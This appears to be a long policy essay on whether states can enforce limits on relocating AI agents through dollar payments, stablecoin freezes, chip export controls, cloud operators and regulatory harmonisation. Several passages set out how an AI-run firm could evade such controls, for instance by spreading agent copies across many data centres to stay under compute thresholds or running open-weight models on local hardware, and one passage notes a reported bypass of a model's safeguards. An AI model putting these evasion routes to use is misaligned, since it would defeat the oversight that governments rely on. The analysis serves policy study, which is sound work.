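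Huione Group, a Cambodian payments conglomerate that laundered money for North Korean hackers and online fraudsters, shows how a business can evade a ban by changing its name. FinCEN cut it off from American banks in October 2025. By November, signs for a company called H-Pay had replaced those of Huione's payment business at its headquarters and several branches. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed to extend the ban to H-Pay and to "any successor entity", meaning anyone who takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. Cambodia's central bank had reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence by then, but FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) warns that another successor may follow.

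FinCEN took eight months to propose covering one new name. An AI agent that can form companies online could change names far more often. The wider definition would make dealing with a successor illegal, but banks would still have to recognise the successor. The registry of credentials that Arbel and colleagues propose would help them do so, but American policy has moved towards less disclosure. In August 2026 FinCEN made permanent the exemption that spares American companies from naming their owners (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

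The law would also need to change. Section 311 covers money laundering, so an unlicensed agent that launders nothing falls outside it. FinCEN can apply Section 311 to a class of transactions instead of a bank, as it did with payments involving ten Mexican gambling establishments (FinCEN, 2025), but it must still identify a money laundering concern. Using the 2006 gambling law as a closer model, Congress could forbid banks to handle payments for AI-run firms that lack a licence. A bank could check for a licence in a public register, but it would have much more trouble enforcing a size limit, since it sees a customer's payments and not how many copies of an agent are running.

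Enforcement through payments also works only if the agent's suppliers, or at least their banks, need dollars. The Malaysian data centre could accept payment in ringgit, which need not pass through New York. Secondary sanctions might still stop the payment, because the data centre's bank needs dollars for other customers. Those sanctions would have little effect if the data centre were in China and used a bank like Kunlun.

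Most strict states can't use this power on their own. Germany could not block the Cayman freight broker's dollar payments without help from the United States. The European Union could restrict payments in euros, the second most used currency, but foreign suppliers don't depend on the currency of a strict state such as Brazil.

### Dollars without a bank

Stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, let an agent hold and send dollars without a bank account. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze their tokens through a blacklist built into the software. Once an issuer blacklists an address, the tokens there can't move, wherever their owner is. Under the US GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, American platforms may offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin only if the issuer can freeze tokens and obeys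 lawful American orders to do so. To issue for the American market, a foreign company must also come from a country whose rules the Treasury considers comparable, register with a federal bank regulator and keep enough reserves in American institutions to pay its American customers.

In March 2025 Tether froze about $28 million belonging to Garantex, a Russian exchange under American sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services. Its customers soon moved to a new exchange, Grinex, which used a rouble-pegged token that neither Tether nor Circle can freeze. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it centrally, although exchanges can refuse to convert it. An AI agent could hold such assets without risking a freeze like Tether's, but it would need suppliers willing to accept them.

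### Does using the power wear it out?

Critics of American sanctions argue that every use gives other countries a reason to build payment systems that Washington can't control. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, which clears payments in yuan, handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, 43 per cent more than the year before. Russian officials say that over 90 per cent of trade with China is now in roubles and yuan, whereas much of it was in dollars before the sanctions.

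The dollar has lost little ground overall. CHIPS, a private network in New York, clears nearly $2 trillion a day, so it takes about three weeks to match the Chinese system's yearly total. The dollar was on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades in April 2025, up slightly from three years earlier. On a Federal Reserve index of international currency use, the dollar scores 64.9, the euro 23.9 and the yuan 3.1, according to Enterprise.

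New networks also don't protect banks that still want access to dollars. In 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction before closing in 2023, largely because firms feared losing their American business. After the United States threatened foreign banks in December 2023 for helping Russia's arms industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, even in yuan.

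So the critics seem right about countries already under heavy sanctions but mostly wrong, so far, about everyone else. That is less reassuring about AI agents than about the dollar, because an AI-run firm needs only a currency it can earn and spend on chips and electricity, not one accepted worldwide. The yuan already meets that need inside China, and its payment system could handle a very large AI firm's payments without anyone in New York seeing them.

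## Compute: chips, clouds and data centres as points of control

An AI-run firm that earns and spends yuan may not need a bank in New York, but it still needs compute, the chips and data centres on which AI systems train and run. The United States has more power over the world's compute than any other state, and since 2022 it has used export law to restrict who can get the most advanced chips. Although these rules target China and a few other countries rather than AI agents, they are the best available test of whether a strict state could stop an agent abroad by cutting off its hardware.

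### Why compute can be counted

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins draw on earlier research arguing that compute is easier to observe and measure than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Chips are made in factories and shipped across borders as cargo, whereas software is hard to count because a copy costs almost nothing and takes up no visible space. A large model needs hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in buildings that use megawatts of electricity.

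Few companies can supply those chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads in designing them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in renting out chips through the cloud, followed by Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China.

A data centre that can't buy Nvidia's chips has far fewer alternatives than a shipowner who dislikes one registry and can choose from dozens. TSMC makes several of the alternative chips as well as Nvidia's.

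### The foreign direct product rule

American export law covers goods that leave the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends it to some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Suppose a Singaporean firm designs an AI chip, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) produces it, and a company in Macau orders it. None of the three is American, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, would still apply four tests.

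1. Origin. The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is. Advanced foundries all use American machines and design software, so the answer is nearly always yes.
2. Performance. The chip must be powerful enough to be on the control list. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.
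3. Destination and use. Some countries, companies and uses require a licence. Macau does.
4. Permission. The foundry must get an American licence before it ships the chip, although the chip will never touch American soil.

Foreign foundries have a strong reason to obey, because a foundry that defied the rule could lose the American machines, parts and software it depends on. When BIS blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, it said foundries would need a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The foundries had done nothing wrong. Correspondent accounts in New York give the United States similar leverage, since in both cases a foreign business obeys to keep something American that it can't easily replace.

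Germany has no comparable power over chips. The Netherlands has some through ASML, and Taiwan has a great deal through TSMC, but most states with strict rules would need US help.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with two slower models, the A800 and H800, that fell just outside the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was part of a tightening a year later that extended the restrictions to those models.

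The 2023 rules also barred sales in third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could therefore rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This jurisdiction shopping for compute is a much closer precedent for AI agents than ships or tax havens, because the companies stayed in China and moved only their computing.

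The United States has at times loosened its controls on chip exports. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Under its conditions, a product's shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half its American sales, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

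In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally addressed rented compute. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide "significant" compute to a company if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

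"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. BIS says these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

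Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless they are for companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. BIS warns that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to get chips.

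A similar rule could work against AI agents. BIS could refuse chips to data centres that rent to unlicensed AI-run firms, as it now does to those that rent too much to Chinese companies. The present rule does not cover AI-run firms, so the hypothetical freight broker, with a Cayman registration and German customers, could go on renting in Malaysia, although its data centre might have more trouble buying new chips.

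### Checking who uses a chip, and where

The November rule depends on sellers and data centres checking their customers. A seller should keep records of how the data centre identifies its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping.

Hidden ownership is as much a problem here as it was for banks. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended, for one year, a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. Without such a rule, a blacklisted company can more easily buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

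BIS is also short of resources. It asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But by July 2026 it had not blacklisted any new entities since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 according to S&P Global (2026).

Location verification would check where chips are instead of vetting the customers who buy them. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to have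 some form of location verification before export.

This would help against chip smuggling but not against renting, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur gives the same reply whether its user is a Malaysian hospital, a Chinese laboratory or an unlicensed AI agent.

### Which countries host the chips

Lehdonvirta and colleagues wanted to know which governments have AI chips on their own territory, where their officials can enter the data centres. They listed every region where six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered computing in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They also interviewed ten experts.

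They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, so most countries had none. Thirty of the 39 had GPUs, but the best GPUs were in very few places.

| Place | Regions with GPUs | Regions with the A100 (2020) | Regions with the H100 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| European Union | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Singapore | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
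| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training AI models, the "Compute South" has older chips better suited to running finished models, and the rest are "Compute Deserts".

The Cayman Islands, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are popular places to register companies or ships, but none had AI chips in a large cloud. They could register an AI-run firm but not host it on a large cloud locally. Several places that attract corporate profits, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore, did have AI chips. But they have large economies and a lot of foreign trade, so they would lose more than a small island would by defying the strict states.

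The map counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen GPUs looks the same as one with many thousands. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips and companies' private data centres. The map has also become outdated quickly. Malaysia had only one region in the census, with chips from 2017, but was a leading importer of AI chips within a few years, and Gulf governments have been bidding for large data centres. Countries can gain substantial computing capacity in less time than a treaty usually takes to come into effect.

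### Who runs the data centres

A state may also have power over the company that operates a data centre, wherever the building is. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much power this gives the United States abroad. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about national computing projects for each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand and ran further searches where the answers were unclear. When they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

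The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
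| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but theirs tend to be large. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent gives an American reach of about 76 per cent.

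That figure is very rough. More than a third of the investment has no identified operator, partly because some projects were still only planned. If American companies ran all of that share, the result would be 93 per cent. But the study almost certainly undercounts China, where governments and companies publish less. It found essentially no AI investment under Chinese operators, although the cloud census had found 27 regions with GPUs in China a year earlier. The 54 per cent also comes from a count of "hyperscale" (very large) data centres and might not hold for smaller ones. It is safer to conclude that American companies operate a large part of the AI hardware outside both countries than to rely on any single percentage.

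Operators could keep records of large customers, check what they use the chips for, and close their accounts. Congress has already used the nationality of cloud companies to reach data stored abroad, through the CLOUD Act. A US order to Microsoft to stop serving an AI-run firm in Brazil would work without any American official going there. But the Brazilian government might forbid Microsoft to comply, and Richardson and colleagues expect the US government would have to negotiate such claims of jurisdiction with host countries.

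China has the same kind of claim over its own companies. In eight countries in the dataset, all the investment with a known operator was under Chinese companies. An order to Amazon or Microsoft would have little effect on an AI-run firm in those countries.

Chips are a second point of control even where the operator is local. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they could identify.

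### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the US government applied export law to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its newest model, for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent the company a letter. It required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

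The letter therefore imposed a licence requirement for foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order the company to cut off Americans. But Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models stayed available.

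The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and users began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

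Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government lifted the controls on both models, but that the company had so far restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations. This may explain why S&P Global calls the reversal partial and why Lutnick's public post mentioned only Fable 5.

It isn't clear that the order was lawful. A user of a hosted model sends it questions and receives answers, but never gets its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this counts as releasing technology to the user, and notes that BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. The November rule avoids the problem because it requires a licence to supply the chips, not to use them over the internet.

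The order worked within hours, whether or not it was lawful. An AI-run firm in the Cayman Islands that depended on Fable 5 lost it at the same time as a firm in Ohio, and the United States needed no help from the Cayman authorities. This is probably the strongest evidence that strict states can still reach agents that move abroad, at least when those agents rent a private model. To escape such an order, a firm would have to stop relying on the developer as well as leave the country.

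The method could not distinguish between users. If Washington wanted to cut off only unlicensed AI-run firms, Anthropic would need to know which accounts belonged to them, and a firm could open new accounts under other names. A firm that lost access to Fable 5 could also switch to another model.

### Models and chips beyond recall

Some of the other models were outside American control, so Lutnick could not have had them withdrawn by writing to an American company. Anthropic reported that one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report and reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. However, Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not unusually dangerous, and the test covered fairly simple flaws, not the most advanced abilities of Mythos 5.

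An open-weight model is harder still to withdraw, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. American export law generally exempts software that is already widely available. BIS had never enforced the Biden administration's control on the weights of the most advanced private models, and the November rule formally removed it. No developer can close the account of an agent that uses an open-weight model, so a state that wants to stop the agent has to look for the chips it runs on.

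Many of those chips are already beyond the United States' practical control. BIS can claim authority over a chip after allowing its export, but the chip will keep working without BIS's approval. The United States can threaten to cut off future sales, which matters to a growing cloud company but much less to an owner who never expected another delivery.

Some buyers get AI chips from smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range shows that even physical goods can be hard to count.

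China also designs its own AI chips, of which Huawei's are the best known, and its cloud companies can rent them to customers abroad. Each American restriction gives other countries another reason to look for substitutes for American technology, and Richardson and colleagues warn that American control will weaken if they find them.

### Training and running compared

Even perfect control of the supply would have to deal with how little compute a finished model needs. By a standard rule of thumb for language models,

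operations to train = 6 × parameters × training tokens

operations to run = 2 × parameters × tokens processed.

A token is a word or part of a word. Dividing the first figure by the second cancels out the number of parameters and leaves three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens processed.

Willison (2026), a software developer, reports running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break produces about 1.6 billion a year. If the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount its developer, Alibaba, reported for an earlier Qwen generation, then training it took as many operations as running one copy at that rate for about 68,000 years. Agents often read far more than they write, and if this one also read ten tokens for every one it wrote, the figure would fall to about 6,000 years.

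The next table converts this into H100 chips. The assumed speed is 40 per cent of the chips' peak when training a model but only 10 per cent when running one, because they then spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. The assumed training total for a leading model is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what the research group Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Newer models may well need more.

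| Task | H100 chips needed | Compared with the 750-chip threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model in 100 days | 146,000 | About 200 times above |
| Train the 27-billion-parameter model in 100 days | 1,700 | About twice as many |
| Run 100,000 copies of that model | 2,700 | Nearly four times above |
| Run 10,000 copies | 270 | Below |
| Run one copy of a trillion-parameter model | 16 | Far below |
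| Run one copy of the 27-billion-parameter model | 1, or a good laptop | Far below |

The trillion-parameter model fills about a terabyte of memory, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. Most servers contain eight chips, so the model needs two servers, or 16 chips. Those two servers could run many copies of the model at once.

The figures for running copies could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since agents that keep long documents in memory need more chips. But the gap between training a leading model and running one copy is about 9,000-fold for the larger model, so an error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion.

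A threshold of 750 chips is well suited to stopping someone from training a leading model, because that would take 750 chips more than fifty years. It is much less useful for stopping someone from training a small model, which would take the same chips under eight months, or from running a fleet of fewer than about 27,000 agents.

### Large fleets and single copies

Compute controls can reach an agent that needs thousands of chips. The firm that owns the agent has to buy the chips from one of a few suppliers or rent them from a cloud company that knows how much each customer uses, and the data centre that houses them will need several megawatts of power. A growth cap is therefore easier to enforce through compute than through access to customers, because the firm can give up customers.

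Even a large fleet is easier to disguise than a training run. In training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so developers put them close together on fast networks. Copies of an agent can work separately, so an owner could rent 50 chips from each of 54 data centres and run 100,000 copies without being a large customer at any of them. The November rule adds up the compute in linked data centres, but the only link between these would be their customer. To detect such a fleet, a regulator would need cloud companies in many countries to report the same customer under the same name.

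No export rule can keep a single copy of an agent from running on a laptop or on two servers in a small office. As models get more efficient, the same hardware will run more capable agents. A state can't enforce a licence or a capital requirement through chips alone, because these rules have to cover small firms as well as large ones. The freight broker, for example, might need only a few copies to run its whole business. If Malaysia shut it down, the owner could restart it on a computer at home.

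## Do states competing for AI firms undermine joint limits?

A strict state that can't enforce its limits on an AI agent abroad might persuade the host state to adopt the same limits. The argument's fourth premise is that states competing to host AI won't agree to this, because lighter rules help them attract firms. The oldest debate about such competition is over where American companies register, and neither side has clearly won after half a century.

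### Delaware and the race to the bottom

Under the internal affairs doctrine, an American company can choose one state's company law and still do business in every state. The state it chooses collects fees and taxes from it. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had registered in Delaware, and such fees and taxes made up about a quarter of the state's revenue.

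*Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) recounts William Cary's 1974 explanation of Delaware's success in attracting company registrations. Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware's legislature and courts favoured managers at shareholders' expense because managers decide where a company registers. He said Delaware would match any state that offered managers something better. Cary called this a race to the bottom and wanted the federal government to set minimum protections for shareholders.

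Ralph Winter, then also a law professor, replied in 1977 that if a state's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares of companies registered there. Raising money would cost those companies more, and their low share prices would attract a buyer who could replace the managers and re-register elsewhere. By this argument, managers have a selfish reason to choose good law. Roberta Romano of Yale agreed, calling state competition "the genius of American corporate law" in a line that LoPucki quotes.

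*The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (Kahan 2023) argues that states' competition is neither a pure race to the bottom nor a pure race to the top. In a pure race to the bottom, managers would have taken all of the shareholders' wealth, and the value of the American stock market shows that they haven't. A pure race to the top would require managers to have no influence over the choice of state, or to want exactly what shareholders want. The moderate versions of the two theories are so similar that the evidence can hardly distinguish them. One possibility is a "crawl upwards", in which managers pick whatever law benefits them most without lowering the share price.

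Others doubted that there was a race. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, found that no state except Delaware stood to earn much from registering public companies or made serious efforts to attract them. Loewenstein thought legislators mostly wrote company law according to their own idea of good policy. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that the real pressure on Delaware came from the federal government, which could take over any issue that became important enough. Countries that compete for AI firms have no such authority above them.

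Several states now compete openly. In 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' access to company records and narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. Texas let companies require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares before suing on the company's behalf, and Nevada also passed a company-friendly law. A federal court has already used the Texas rule to dismiss a suit by a Southwest Airlines shareholder who owned 100 shares, according to A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026).

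*DExit* (2026) reports that Delaware's share of companies going public fell from over 80 per cent in 2022–2024 to just under 62 per cent in 2025, while Nevada took nearly 17 per cent. Ten companies had moved their registration to Texas by mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising 'DExit' Trend* (2026). These are still small numbers. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The State of US Reincorporations* finds that the companies that move mostly have a large or controlling shareholder.

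In 2026, Dell's move to Texas was certain to pass because Michael Dell and one investment firm together held enough votes. Texas Capital Bancshares, which had no such bloc, lost its vote that year after the two main firms that advise shareholders opposed the move. Winter's mechanism can work when outside investors have a say, but an AI-run firm with a single owner has none to object.

LoPucki expects the race to end in "no meaningful regulation at all", rather than at the top or the bottom, because companies would rather have no regulation and can choose who regulates them. In *Corporate Charter Competition*, a summary of his argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he adds that voters can't restore the lost rules without first ending the competition, which he considers nearly impossible. The three laws of 2025 fit his prediction, because all three helped managers or controlling shareholders. But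 interest groups may explain part of this. *Should Corporate Law Go Private* (2025) argues that they shaped Delaware's amendments in ways that don't fit the state's stated aim of keeping its companies.

### Who pays for lax rules

Winter's reply depends on shareholders being able to pay less for shares in a company if they dislike the law that governs it. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven lorry had no similar way to bargain over the law. Limits on AI agents exist largely to protect people like this pedestrian, so the most hopeful theory of charter competition doesn't apply to those limits.

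Winter's account might carry over if a court could make an agent's insurer compensate the pedestrian. The insurer would then charge more to cover agents registered in places with lax rules, much as investors do in that account. But this requires a law that makes the agent's owner carry insurance, and the owner may have moved to avoid such a law.

Loewenstein sees little danger to the public in states competing for incorporations, because company law deals with managers and shareholders while other laws protect everyone else. LoPucki answers that company law also decides who can control a company and what the police can find out about it. There is little evidence to settle this. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) says scholars have written almost nothing about how the choice of where to incorporate helps or deters companies that break the law.

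### The case for competition

Some people want countries to compete over AI rules. A July 2025 opinion piece, republished by Human Progress, compares regulators to restaurants, which serve customers better when they have a rival nearby. It warns that American licensing of AI could drive the industry abroad, as registration rules once drove away the merchant fleet, and it recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups.

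The examples are weaker than the general idea. The piece mostly praises low taxes, quick company formation and good infrastructure, none of which requires lax safety rules. Estonia is also in the European Union, so moving there would not let a firm escape the AI Act.

A better argument for letting countries compete is that nobody yet knows which rules for AI agents work. If ten countries try different licensing systems, the others can copy the best one, and a country whose licence adds only paperwork will learn this when firms leave. A single worldwide rule written in 2026 could be wrong everywhere, and large developers might have helped write it to keep smaller ones out. This is a good reason to let countries differ over fees, forms and perhaps capital requirements, but a poor one where a failed experiment in one country would harm the rest.

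### How firms win over a host

Firms can win over a government that isn't corrupt. Lancieri and colleagues describe how a company that saves money by moving can share some of the savings with its new host through jobs, taxes and exports. This gives the host a reason to keep its rules light, even though much of the resulting harm falls on other countries.

Ireland, for example, offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation inside the EU. The companies employed local people at high salaries and raised Irish exports, which gave Ireland a growing reason to please them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands began to match its terms.

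Ireland's case also shows that other states can overrule a host state when they share institutions with it. Under EU data protection law, the Irish regulator takes the lead on companies with their European headquarters in Ireland. In 2022 it proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but proposed no fine. Other countries' regulators objected, the board they all sit on overruled Ireland, and in 2023 Meta was fined 1.2 billion euros. The Emirates and Singapore share no such board with the states whose rules an AI-run firm might want to escape.

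Lancieri and colleagues think that competition between governments, and between governments and companies, can settle into four arrangements.

1. Multiple local regimes. Each country has its own rules, firms adapt their products cheaply, and governments tolerate some arbitrage. Consumer protection works this way.
2. International harmonisation. Governments agree on common rules because differences have become too expensive. Competition authorities moved in this direction after conflicts over cross-border mergers.
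3. Unilateral imposition. One large market's rules spread through the Brussels effect.
4. Fragmentation. Every country insists on its own rules, even if products become worse or companies leave.

Only harmonisation reliably stops an AI agent that can give up a market from avoiding limits by moving elsewhere. Local and fragmented regimes leave other jurisdictions open to it, and a cap on growth is unlikely to spread through the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues doubted in 2025 that countries would broadly harmonise their AI rules. They thought it would take something like a growing international consensus that AI threatens mankind and needs safeguards comparable to those on nuclear weapons.

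### When hosting pays

Selfish hosting can be put as a simple rule. Hosting a firm pays if

host's gain > host's share of the harm × total expected harm.

The table applies this to four invented cases, in millions of dollars a year.

| Host and activity | Host's gain | Expected harm worldwide | Host's share | Harm to host | Net result for host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small haven, shifted profits | 5 | 100 | 0% | 0 | +5 |
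| Small haven, an agent that defrauds foreigners | 5 | 100 | 1% | 1 | +4 |
| Large state, an agent that defrauds people everywhere | 5 | 100 | 20% | 20 | −15 |
| Small haven, an AI system that could cause a disaster | 50 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | −50 |

Being a tax haven is profitable at almost any scale because the lost tax revenue comes from other governments' budgets and not the haven's own. Hosting fraud against foreigners is similar, and a haven would need outside pressure to give up either.

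A dangerous AI system is different because it may also harm the country that hosts it. The 10,000 in the last row could stand for a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Even a haven that bore only a hundredth of this would lose more than it earned. The haven's real share might well be larger, since an agent that got out of control would start with access to the local power grid and networks. And if the disaster killed everyone, a small country would lose everything, just as a large one would.

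So the tax precedent probably exaggerates how hard it would be to get havens to refuse the most dangerous systems. But a government acts on its own estimate of the danger, which may be too low. If the haven in the last row thought the risk was a third as large, it would expect 33 million of harm and 50 million of gain, and would accept the firm. The data centre's jobs and taxes also arrive at once, while any harm may come after political leaders have left office.

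### France, Brussels, Washington and the Gulf

Governments have relaxed or resisted AI rules to help their own industries. In November 2023, as the EU was finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral to protect, a Paris start-up founded that spring and advised by a former French digital minister. Mistral was a national AI champion, meaning an AI company that a government supports or shields as a strategic asset.

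The final Act included binding duties, but they were lighter for most models, and open-weight models, such as those Mistral published, were partly exempt. A few months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. The French government had defended the company as a European alternative to American ones, so some members of the European Parliament felt misled. France won concessions but couldn't block the rules alone, because EU members vote on such laws by majority. No international body can impose rules on the United States or China by majority vote.

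The EU later delayed part of the Act. Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were to begin in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Concerns about competitiveness had already been growing. Lancieri and colleagues cite a 2024 expert report, commissioned by the president of the European Commission, that called the Act overly complex and recommended reform to protect Europe's place in global AI competition.

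The delay is only moderate evidence for the fourth premise. The same law added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on time. The technical standards companies needed to meet the high-risk duties were also late, so some delay might have happened without foreign competition.

The US federal government has gone further by working against other governments' rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the ban's supporters warned of losing the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states' federal broadband money.

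The administration has used trade pressure against foreign digital rules too. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. Similar pressure won American companies their exemption from the global minimum tax. This pressure matters more than anything a small haven could do, because a large state can keep its own rules light and make strict rules expensive for other countries.

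Gulf governments offer energy, money and land. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. A month earlier, Saudi Arabia had published a draft law to create "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil where foreign law could govern the data.

A special legal zone could help or hurt a state with strict AI rules, depending on whose law applies there. If a data centre in Riyadh came under German law, Germany would gain some authority over machines outside its borders. If the owner of the machines could choose any law, it could pick a lenient one, much as US companies incorporate in Delaware because they prefer its corporate law. Either way, Gulf hosts depend on a few foreign chip suppliers, so they can't set their terms alone.

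### Does restraint lose ground?

Governments usually justify light rules by citing the danger of falling behind. Vice President Vance said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI warned the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

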